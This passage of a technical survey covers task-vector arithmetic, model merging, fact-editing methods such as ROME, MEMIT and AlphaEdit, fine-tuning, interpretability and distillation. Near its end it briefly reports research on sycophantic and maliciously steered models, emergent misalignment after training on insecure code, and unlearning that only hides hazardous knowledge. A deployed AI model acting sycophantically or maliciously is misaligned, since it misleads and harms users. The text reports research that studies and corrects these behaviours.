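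The same researchers got a different result when they chose models with distinct roles. For each of two base models, they took three mathematics models and three medical models. With task arithmetic and TIES, merging all six did about as well in each field as merging only that field's three. Adding an unrelated field therefore did little harm, but the results don't show how much of the original skill survived, because the comparison was between two merges.

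The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Specialists with the same base, separate fields and short training can keep most of what they learned when merged, and K2-Horizon's specialists kept nearly all of it on most tests. Merging a random collection of public models mostly yields a slightly better version of the base. Nobody has yet tried K2-Horizon's formulas on such a collection, so a better method might still improve the result.

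Some developers now merge models as a starting point for further training. The K2 Team merged two specialists for its smallest model by task arithmetic, then improved the result by distillation. Kuaishou's distillation also began from the plain average that had kept only 24% of the gain. For each field, Liang and colleagues compared the model's 32 most likely next words or word fragments with the specialist's. Starting from the average instead of the original checkpoint raised the overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, which made the specialists easier to imitate.

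## Adding and subtracting task vectors

Subtracting a task vector is meant to remove a behavior from a model, whereas merging adds together what several specialist models have learned. A developer trains a copy of the model to do more of something unwanted, then subtracts the resulting vector from the original model. Ilharco and colleagues tested this in 2022, along with addition and a third operation, the analogy, which combines addition and subtraction. In most later work, researchers try to explain these results or make them more reliable.

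### Subtracting an ability

The image experiments used three sizes of CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with written labels. The eight target tasks included recognising cars, textures, traffic signs and handwritten digits. For each task, the team subtracted the task vector from the original weights, then measured accuracy on that task and on ImageNet, which served as a control.

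They compared subtraction with two alternatives, a random vector that matched the task vector's size in every layer and gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the target task at each step instead of lowering it as ordinary training does. The table shows average accuracy for the largest model.

| | Target tasks (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the target task | 94.0 | 72.6 |
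| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector and the task vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but the task vector lowered target accuracy by 45.8 points and the random vector by only 3.9. The direction of the change therefore matters as well as its size. Gradient ascent eliminated the target ability and most of the others.

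The drop in accuracy varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits, but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on scenes such as churches and towers. The team suspected that scenes and cars were harder to remove because ImageNet contains similar pictures. Removing the overlapping categories from the control test barely changed the results.

For text, the team fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on online comments that people had rated as highly toxic. They subtracted the resulting vector and generated 1,000 texts from a prompt chosen to provoke toxic replies. In the largest version they tested, the share that a classifier labelled toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments was worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic texts and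 a perplexity of 17.2.

Subtraction helped smaller models less. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium, and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-2 Small in *Mastering Task Arithmetic* and found almost no effect, with the share falling from 1.3% to 1.1%.

### Choosing the strength

The small losses on the control tests partly reflect how Ilharco and colleagues chose the strength, λ. For images, they tried 21 values from 0 to 1 and kept the largest that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. For GPT-2, they kept the largest value that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5, which is exactly how much it rose in the largest version. The main result is therefore how much of the target behaviour disappeared within these limits.

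Trying each value of the scaling coefficient takes one pass of arithmetic over the weights and one round of testing, without any training. The developer needs tests for the trait being changed and for the abilities that should be preserved, but doesn't need to understand how the network works. Abilities that aren't tested, such as CLIP's ability to read text in a photograph, could be damaged without the developer noticing.

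Skipping the tests can leave a model worse than the original. When Yoshida and colleagues added the vectors for all eight image tasks to the smallest CLIP model at full strength, its average accuracy fell from 47.3% to 19.9%. With the best strength they tried, the same vectors raised it to 70.4%. Subtracting single vectors at full strength cut accuracy on the target task to 10.9%, but it also cut ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 44.7%.

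In Ilharco and colleagues' addition experiments, multiplying the sum of the task vectors by a strength between 0.3 and 0.5 was often close to the best choice, although the best value varied a lot depending on which vectors were added. Giving each vector its own strength quickly becomes impractical. With eleven possible values for each of eight vectors, there are about 214 million combinations. In one experiment with three vectors, separate strengths raised accuracy by 0.7 points but took about a thousand tests instead of ten.

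### Addition and analogies

Adding pairs of image vectors gave single models that kept, on average, 98.9% of the separate specialists' accuracy. When all eight vectors were available, the best combined model kept 91.2%. Training one model on all eight tasks together kept 99.4%, so addition was less accurate, but it needed no new training and no access to the original data. Adding vectors from pairs of language models that other people had trained and published kept 96.7%.

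Adding a task vector from someone else's model can also slightly improve a model fine-tuned for a particular task. The team started with models fine-tuned for four language tests and tried adding vectors from 427 public models. For each test, they used held-out data to choose the best vector and how strongly to add it. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6.

An analogy estimates a vector for a task with little or no data of its own. If A is to B as C is to D, then

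t_D ≈ t_C + (t_B − t_A)

Suppose a developer wants to recognise sketches of lions but has only photographs of lions, photographs of dogs and sketches of dogs. Subtracting the vector for dog photographs from the vector for lion photographs should capture what separates a lion from a dog, and adding the result to the vector for dog sketches should help a model recognise lion sketches. In experiments like this with many kinds of object, accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 points over the original model, roughly the same gain as collecting and labelling about a hundred pictures would have given.

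The team also used an analogy to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews. They took a vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added one for the general language of Yelp and subtracted one for the general language of Amazon. This raised a small language model's accuracy from 88.6% with the Amazon training alone to 89.9%, about halfway to the 91.1% it reached with labelled Yelp reviews. A large model's accuracy rose only from 95.0% to 95.1%.

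In the most striking result, the largest CLIP model identified every picture of a king in a set of 50 after the team edited it with vectors for queens, men and women. The original model scored zero because the team had replaced the category's name with "something" to imitate a new concept. The result is less convincing than it looks, because the comparison doesn't show how much the vectors for men and women contributed. The queen vector alone may have taught the model to label pictures of royalty as "something".

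### Why the effects can add up

Over a small enough distance, almost any smooth function behaves like a straight line. Let f(x; W) be the network's output for an input x, and let g(x) be the list of rates at which that output changes as each weight changes. For two task vectors, the first-order approximation is

f(x; W + λ_1 t_1 + λ_2 t_2) ≈ f(x; W) + λ_1 t_1·g(x) + λ_2 t_2·g(x)

The dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. Each vector adds its own term, but the second vector still affects the first task unless t_2·g(x) is zero for the first task's inputs.

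A model with two inputs and two weights shows the difference:

y = w_1 · x_1 + w_2 · x_2

Here the approximation is exact, and g(x) is the input. Let both weights start at 1. The first task has the input (1, 0) and the answer 3. The base outputs 1, so training raises the first weight by 2, and t_1 = (2, 0). The second task has the input (0, 1) and the answer 5, so t_2 = (0, 4). Adding both vectors to the base weights gives (3, 5), which produces the right answer on both tasks.

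Now suppose the second task has input (1, 1) and answer 6. The base outputs 2, and gradient descent raises both weights equally, so t_2 = (2, 2). Adding both vectors to the base gives (5, 3). The model then outputs 5 for the first task instead of 3, and 8 for the second instead of 6, because each vector adds 2 to the other task's output. Subtracting t_1 from the base gives (−1, 1), which also changes the second task's output, from 2 to 0.

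Real networks have a second source of error, because their weights multiply one another. For example, adding the vectors of specialists A and C to the toy network raised its slope from 6 to 24. Each vector alone adds 6, so the approximation gives 18. The other 6 comes from the product of the two weight changes, which the approximation leaves out.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether treating the network as linear in its weights explains Ilharco and colleagues' results. They replaced CLIP with its first-order approximation and applied the same task vectors. With all eight vectors added, the smallest model's average accuracy was 71.4% using the real network and 57.1% using the approximation. Task arithmetic on the real network must therefore also depend on its nonlinearity.

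The approximation had less interference. Its combined model kept 81.9% of its specialist models' accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary network, and subtraction lowered target accuracy to 14.8% instead of 24.0%. Fine-tuning the approximation from the start worked even better, with 76.5% accuracy after addition and 10.9% target accuracy after subtraction. Such a model takes two to three times as long to run, according to Yoshida and colleagues.

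Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that task arithmetic depends on *weight disentanglement*, meaning that each task vector changes the network's outputs only for inputs from its own task. They measured departures from disentanglement by counting how often one task's predictions changed when they added the other task's vector. Changes were rare close to the base weights and more common when λ was above 1, which is one reason small values work best. Randomly initialised networks didn't have the property, so pre-training must produce it.

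Weight disentanglement is an incomplete explanation because it nearly restates what successful task arithmetic means. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) makes this criticism and looks for a cause of disentanglement. It proves that a certain property of the network is enough to produce disentanglement, and that the same property makes weight vectors perpendicular to one another. Nobody can impose the property directly, so the paper's method encourages perpendicular weight vectors during fine-tuning, which improved several kinds of task arithmetic.

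Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases*, take a more general approach that doesn't depend on the architecture. If no task vector has a squared length above C, no two vectors have a cosine similarity above ε, and the loss on another task has curvature L, then subtracting a vector raises that other task's loss by at most

L · C · (3/2 + ε)

When the vectors are at right angles, ε = 0 and the limit is 1.5 · L · C. When they point the same way, it rises to only 2.5 · L · C. As in Song and Zheng's limit for averaging, the possible damage grows with the square of the distance, so keeping fine-tuning short matters more here than choosing unrelated tasks. The matching result for addition assumes that the strengths sum to one, so it covers averages of specialists but not vectors added at full strength.

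### Related, unrelated and opposed tasks

Ilharco and colleagues mostly combined largely unrelated tasks. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when tasks are related. Their proofs apply to a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the usual architecture for language models. Each task depends on one pattern in the input. The similarity between two tasks' patterns, α, ranges from −1 for opposed tasks to 1 for identical ones, with 0 for unrelated tasks.

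Adding the second vector to a model that already has the first works for unrelated or related tasks if λ is at least slightly more than 1 − α, but no value of λ works for opposed tasks. Related tasks need less of the second vector because the first already provides part of the same effect. By subtracting a vector, a developer can remove a task that is unrelated or opposed to the one worth keeping, but can remove a related task only if the similarity is slight.

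To test this, the team trained an image model to tell odd digits from even ones, using digits coloured red or green. In the first task, colour alone gave the right answer for 95% of the pictures. In the second, it did so for 50%, 90% or 5%, which made the two tasks unrelated, related or opposed, respectively. The table shows accuracy at the best strength for each aim.

| Second task | Keeping both: first task | Keeping both: second task | Dropping the second: first task | Dropping the second: second task |
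|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 91.8 | 88.4 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Related | 95.6 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Opposed | 79.5 | 62.5 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

The results for addition fit the theory well, but those for subtraction are weaker evidence. A model that classified by colour alone would score 95% on the first task and 50%, 90% or 5% on the second, almost exactly the figures in the last two columns. The edited models behaved as if they had learned only the first task. This is to be expected, because the experiment started from a model without the second vector, so there was little to remove. The proof has the same limitation, since for unrelated tasks it counts leaving the model unchanged (λ = 0) as a success.

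In a second, fairer test, Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. They then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter book. The model's ability to reproduce that book, measured by the overlap between its output and the original, fell by 37%. For the second Harry Potter book it fell by 35%, and for *Pride and Prejudice* by 15%.

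This edit might suit someone who wanted to remove everything by one author, since it also damaged the second book, but a developer who had to remove only the first book could not use it. Even the damage to the Austen novel was about two-fifths of the damage to the target. A vector from a lighter form of fine-tuning, which trained only 0.35% as many numbers, was somewhat more selective, with falls of 36%, 24% and 14%.

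### Training vectors to stay out of each other's way

If interference comes from the terms t_2·g(x) on the first task's inputs and t_1·g(x) on the second's, a developer can measure those terms and train them to be small. Yoshida and colleagues call their measure τJp, after the task vector (τ) and the Jacobian, the mathematical name for the table of rates in g. For two tasks it is

τJp = ½ · (‖t_1·g(x_2)‖² + ‖t_2·g(x_1)‖²)

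where x_1 and x_2 are inputs from the two tasks, and the measure averages over many of them. In the two-weight example with overlapping inputs, both products are 2, so τJp is ½ · (4 + 4) = 4. In the version without overlap it is zero. Across pairs of image tasks, a higher τJp went with a larger loss of accuracy, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.84 depending on the size of the model.

The team then added τJp to the loss during fine-tuning, using the first-order approximation of the network. This penalises any change that would affect the other tasks. With all eight vectors added, the smallest CLIP model reached 84.5%, compared with 74.3% for the approximation without the penalty. The strength λ also no longer mattered much, as setting it to 1 gave 84.2%.

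Subtraction also improved, with target accuracy falling to 6.7%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary task vectors, for the same loss of accuracy on ImageNet. In the small GPT-2, the share of toxic texts fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, again with a rise of 0.5 in perplexity. Subtraction still needed a search for the right strength, because no single value is best in theory.

The penalty requires sample inputs, but not correct answers, from every task it is meant to protect. When the team protected only the tasks that came earlier in a sequence, accuracy was 83.6%, nearly as high as with full protection. Applying the penalty for 100 steps to an already trained vector brought one badly interfering pair to above 99% of the specialists' accuracy. The developer has to know which abilities are worth protecting, but not where the network stores them.

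### Removal or suppression

A low score after subtraction could mean that the network has lost an ability or that it has stopped using it. Ilharco and colleagues' result for handwritten digits suggests the second. A network that could no longer tell digits apart would be right about 10% of the time by chance, and so would one that gave the same answer to every picture. The edited model was right only 2.7% of the time, so its answers must still depend on which digit is in the picture.

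Relearning tests check this more directly. A tester briefly fine-tunes the edited model on a small amount of related or even unrelated data, then checks whether the ability returns faster than a model without it could learn it. It usually does in studies of language models that are supposed to have forgotten something, so most methods of forgetting seem to suppress knowledge more than they erase it. Ilharco and colleagues didn't run such a test on their models, so their figures measure behaviour immediately after the edit.

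Fine-tuning can bring back a behaviour without restoring the original weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose weights had been edited to steer behaviour by changing the strength of one internal direction. Further fine-tuning could weaken the steering, but in 20 runs it reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, and 0.09% on average. Although it changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, almost none of that change undid the edit. The old behaviour must have come back by other routes through the network.

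This kind of edit affects one direction, whereas a task vector usually changes most of the weights, so subtraction may be harder to get around, though this is uncertain. A developer could not tell whether the behaviour had returned just by checking that the subtracted weights were still in place.

Subtraction also works least well on traits a model already shows strongly, which may be the ones developers most need to remove. Ilharco and colleagues found that the more fine-tuning had improved performance on a task, the more subtraction reduced it. Training a model further on a trait it already shows strongly changes little, so the resulting vector gives only a vague direction to move away from. The researchers suspect this is why subtraction did relatively little to stop CLIP recognising celebrities.

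In such cases they recommend gradient ascent at partial strength. Full gradient ascent ruined the model, but moving only part of the way from the original weights towards the ruined ones gave a better trade-off between target and control accuracy than subtraction did. Gradient ascent does so badly in the table above because it was run without λ, which let the developers of the other methods stop before the damage became serious.

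### Effects on particular groups

A model's average accuracy can stay the same while it treats some people worse. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, studied this in a hate speech detector built on a language model with 7 billion weights. They tested addition but not subtraction. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the comments about each demographic group, added the task vectors, and compared the result with one model fine-tuned on all the comments.

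They measured unfairness in two ways. One is the gap between groups in how often the model flags a comment. The other is the larger of two gaps, one in how often it flags comments correctly and one in how often it flags them wrongly. Addition was fairer than ordinary fine-tuning for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups. Some groups were small, with 59 comments in the smallest, so individual results may be unreliable.

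The strength, λ, affected fairness and accuracy differently. In the tests on gender, accuracy peaked at a λ of about 0.2, where the gaps between groups were relatively large. Above 0.3, accuracy stayed competitive and the gaps shrank. A developer who tuned λ for accuracy alone could have picked one of the least fair settings without noticing.

Adding one group's vector to the finished model had mixed effects. The vector for men narrowed both gaps overall. The vector for women raised accuracy on comments about trans women but tended to make the results for men less fair, and the vector for Native Americans widened the gaps without changing accuracy. Adding a group's vector can therefore harm another group or fail to help the intended one, and only a test broken down by group will show this.

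### Personality traits in current language models

GPT-2 and CLIP are old models, and toxic language is easy to detect. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, published in 2025, Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger applied the idea to modern chat models and to traits that matter more for safety. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, each on a small and narrow set of examples, and subtracted one set of changes from the other:

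t_trait = t_more − t_less

Subtracting one run's vector from the other's cancels whatever the two runs have in common. Suppose that training on short answers changes the first of two weights by 1 in both runs, while the trait changes the second weight by 2 in one run and by −2 in the other. The vectors are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their difference is (0, 4), which contains only the effect of the trait. The opposite run should also help when a model already shows the trait strongly, because it has plenty of room to move in the other direction.

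Fierro and Roger subtracted such a vector to make models less sycophantic, and added one to make models behave maliciously, as a test of how much control the method gives. They compared it with activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal signals while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The effects of changing the weights often carried over better to situations unlike the training examples, and behaviour shifted further before general ability began to suffer. General ability still declined at high strengths, so choosing λ again means balancing a stronger effect against lost ability.

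They also used the method to repair side effects. Fine-tuning a chat model for a particular job can make it more sycophantic or less willing to refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the trait vector afterwards undid only part of this drift, but it kept the improvement at the job. This is more selective than rolling back the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. However, a developer would first need to notice the trait and write examples of it.

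Trait vectors may also help detect faults that tests have missed. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. Fierro and Roger found preliminary evidence that the weight changes from such training point partly in the same direction as their vector for malicious behaviour. A developer could compare every training update with that vector and be warned of a problem before it appeared in the model's outputs. This use of arithmetic comes closer to understanding the model than the others do, because it links a direction in the weights to a trait people can recognise.

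## Comparison with precise edits and with further training

A precise edit, unlike the whole-model operations, relies on a theory of where the network stores a fact. If such understanding is already useful, precise edits should work better than methods that need no such theory, including ordinary further training.

### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

The best-known theory comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs of the model.

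1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal signals as it predicts "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the signals for "The Space Needle" and run the model again, which usually ruins the prediction.
3. Keep the noise, put back one of the recorded signals, and see how far "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one signal in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layer's MLP, a small network that processes each token separately.

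Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs work as memories. The first of an MLP's two weight matrices turns the subject into a list of numbers, the key. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value that carries what the model knows about the subject. Their editing method, ROME, finds the subject's key, k, by averaging over short texts that end with its name. It then searches for a value, v, that makes the model give the new answer without changing its general description of the subject. Finally, it changes W so that k produces v:

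W_new = W + (v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text, records how heavily other keys use each direction. Suppose W has only two weights, (3, 5), and the key is (1, 1), so the output is 8 and the new fact needs 10. If C has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, other facts mostly use the second weight, so ROME puts nine-tenths of the change into the first, giving (4.8, 5.2). The output for a subject with the key (0, 1) then rises from 5 to 5.2, whereas an even split would have raised it to 6.

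Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two rival methods also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, but ROME didn't.

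ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Its successor MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), can insert about a hundred times as many facts as earlier methods, but it also needs separate edits for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for each layer as

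Δ = (M − WK) · Kᵀ · (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where K holds all the new keys and M their target values. Unlike ROME, this formula strikes a balance between the new facts and the old ones. In the example above, it would raise the output from 8 to about 9.05 instead of all the way to 10.

### Whether location predicts where to edit

On average, ROME's edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when they were made in the middle layers that tracing had picked out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this also held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at several layers.

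Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but the edits worked anyway. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages slightly exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the last layer's failure probably accounts for most of the variation, leaving little for the tracing results to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models and measures of success. In a version of the task they designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, the tracing results did predict success to some extent, but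 always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Meng and colleagues' theory was therefore good enough to produce a working method, but knowing where a particular fact seemed to be stored didn't improve the edit.

### Realistic tests

CounterFact is a lenient test, because the model only has to give one answer a higher probability than another. Other editing tests feed the model the correct answer as it replies, and cut the reply off at the correct length. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that these practices hide many errors. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name.

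Researchers took ordinary questions that Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights, had answered wrongly, made one edit for each, and let the model answer freely. The average success rate across editing methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual conditions. Two methods that store their edits in added memory lowered the average, succeeding on 1.2% and 21.6% of the questions. ROME succeeded on 58.5%, MEMIT on 55.2% and a form of fine-tuning on 61.1%. On the newer Llama-3, ROME reached 69.1% and fine-tuning 56.0%.

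Single edits also did little damage to unrelated answers, so ROME is a reasonable tool for an isolated correction. No whole-model operation can make a correction that isolated. Restoring a checkpoint removes everything the model learned after it was saved, and subtracting a vector for one Harry Potter book damaged the model's memory of the next book almost as much as its memory of the target book.

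The results were much worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another. ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% at best and MEMIT's to 0.2%. Fine-tuning had a success rate between 23% and 53%, depending on the model, but ruined most answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method the team tried in batches reached 30% for 1,000 edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already reported that successive edits affect other facts and erase earlier edits.

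### AlphaEdit and its limits

AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, is designed to prevent this damage by allowing changes only in directions that the protected facts don't use. In the two-weight example, if every protected key lies along (0, 1), only the first weight may change. The edit changes the weights to (5, 5), which produces 10 for the new fact and still exactly 5 for the protected one.

The protection covers only the facts that AlphaEdit sampled at the start. AlphaEdit discourages damage to earlier edits but can't rule it out. Suppose a second edit needs the key (1, 2) to produce 20. With the second weight fixed at 5, the first weight would have to be 10, but the first edit needs it to be 5. Real layers have far more free directions, but the number is still limited.

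*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated and extended the original tests. For CounterFact, the table shows how often each model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

| Model | Before editing (%) | 2,000 edits (%) | 5,000 edits (%) | 10,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
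| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

At 2,000 edits, the original claims about changing facts still held. By 5,000, every model did about as well as random guessing between the two answers. GPT-J later recovered, which is hard to explain because the later edits were made on top of the earlier ones, and Suresh and Hariharan don't rule out a measurement fault. Llama-3's decline is more certain because it also appeared in tests of general ability. By 10,000 edits, its score on the reading test BoolQ had dropped from above 0.8 to below 0.1. It also became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

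AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Gemma-2, possibly because Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output in a way that breaks the method's mathematics. It also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but this is weak evidence because the unedited Phi-3 already scored near chance on CounterFact. The edited models often wrote incoherent text. A bug in the published code caused part of this, but the problem remained after Suresh and Hariharan worked around the bug.

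### Further training as an editing method

Fine-tuning had a poor reputation as a way to edit models, partly because of how researchers applied it. They trained the model on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary training goes through the whole set several times in small batches. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that a slightly modified version of ordinary training could match or beat specialised editors on large sets of facts.

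In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) raised one fine-tuning method's success on Llama-3 from 75.3% to 99.7% on 1,000 facts by going through the whole set repeatedly. They then compared their improved version of the method with precise edits on 3,000 facts, letting the models answer freely. These are the results for Llama-3 with 8 billion weights.

| Method | Success (%) | Success on rephrased questions (%) | General ability | Seconds per edit |
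|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | – | 57.3 | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 0.3 |

On two other models, fine-tuning again succeeded on about 99% of the facts, while AlphaEdit succeeded on about 3%. On CounterFact, precise edits with AlphaEdit or MEMIT did better than fine-tuning when irrelevant text came before the question, at least until the team fine-tuned on the same kind of varied examples that those methods use.

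Fine-tuning also worked at a much larger scale. After 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights, it succeeded on 99.8% of the facts and 57.6% of rephrased questions. The model's general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

This kind of fine-tuning is somewhat precise, since it changes only one layer or one matrix. Training all the weights worked poorly. But the team chose the location by trial, testing 160 options in Llama-3. Training at almost any of them gave near-perfect success on the edited facts, so the choice mattered mainly for rephrased questions and general ability. Theory had correctly suggested that the second MLP matrix was a good candidate, but the best layers differed between models.

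The drawback is that the developer needs all the facts at once. When new facts arrive, the developer has to retrain the model on the accumulated set or on new batches. Yang, Tang and colleagues consider this practical because each round of training is short.

### More readable neurons

Better knowledge of networks could still improve precise edits. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable on their own. For years, many researchers had thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts, so they trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. Cammarata attributes much of the earlier evidence to flaws in old image models and weak research tools, and presents his claim as a working hypothesis.

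Other work supports parts of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a model's behaviour based on MLP neurons can be as compact as one based on sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise.

One reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, someone editing a large model may have many more neurons to consider.

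*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron, for example, adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The paper also reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. Someone editing a fact could therefore read its components more easily than researchers used to think, but would seldom find the fact in one place.

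Neither argument has yet produced a better edit. Cammarata's is about reading networks, and the closest result to an edit comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They steered a model's behaviour with selected neurons about as well as with trained methods, which saves the training but doesn't improve the result. They also used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and to help show that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge probably only hide it.

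These uses are closer to Amodei's idea of diagnosing a model and then treating it with blunt tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in that direction, shifting its main effort from seeking a full account of how networks work to monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

### Joint training and distillation

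Further training is also an alternative to merging when a developer wants one model with several skills. The simplest method is joint training, which mixes examples of every task into one run. It avoids the interference that spoiled the sum of specialists A and C, because the loss depends on both weights together and the weights stop changing once the slope reaches 12.

Direct comparisons mostly favour joint training. In the paper that introduced TIES, a jointly trained model beat the merged model by 7.5 to 15.3 points. The main exception is the study of merged PaLM-2 models, some of which did better than a jointly trained model on kinds of task that neither had been trained on.

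Joint training needs all the data in one place, and adding a skill later means more training. Merging needs only the weights, so it suits someone who has downloaded specialist models without their training data. Song and Zheng describe merging as an alternative to full retraining that takes little compute, which is mainly true when the specialist models already exist.

Distillation from several teachers starts with specialists too, but combines their behaviour instead of their weights. In the on-policy version, the student model writes an answer, and the teacher for that field gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities, often measured as

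gap = Σ p · ln(p/q)

where p is the student's probability for a token, q is the teacher's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%, the gap is about 0.22. It is zero when they agree. Because the student practises on its own answers, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. The teachers can have different architectures from the student, which rules out ordinary merging, though this version of distillation is simplest when they all use the same tokens.

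Kuaishou ran the clearest comparison of distillation and merging. Distillation kept nearly all of the specialist models' gains, while the best merge kept less than half. However, distillation required additional training, and the merges required only arithmetic.

The K2 Team chose merging over on-policy distillation to combine the specialists for its largest model, but used both merging and distillation for its smallest *K2-Horizon* model, which has 0.9 billion weights. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied to a late checkpoint of the small model, reduced the variety of its answers and its performance, so the team alternated between mathematics and programming, with two rounds of each. It then trained one specialist for following instructions and another for science and mathematics, merged them by task arithmetic, and refined the result by distillation from several teachers instead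 of the final fine-tuning that the largest model received. These stages took 3.6 days, excluding the first round of mathematics, for which the team logged no duration. This example shows that merging and distillation can complement each other, but not which is better, because the team used them in succession.

### The options side by side

The costs below leave out the original pre-training.

| Operation | What it needs | What it costs | What it can target | What it typically breaks |
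|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | An intact checkpoint from before the fault | About a day for a model in service; during training, the discarded steps | Everything learned since the save | Improvements made since the save |
| Fork and select | A checkpoint, different training for each copy, and good tests | One training run per copy, plus testing | Anything a test can measure | Qualities that the tests miss |
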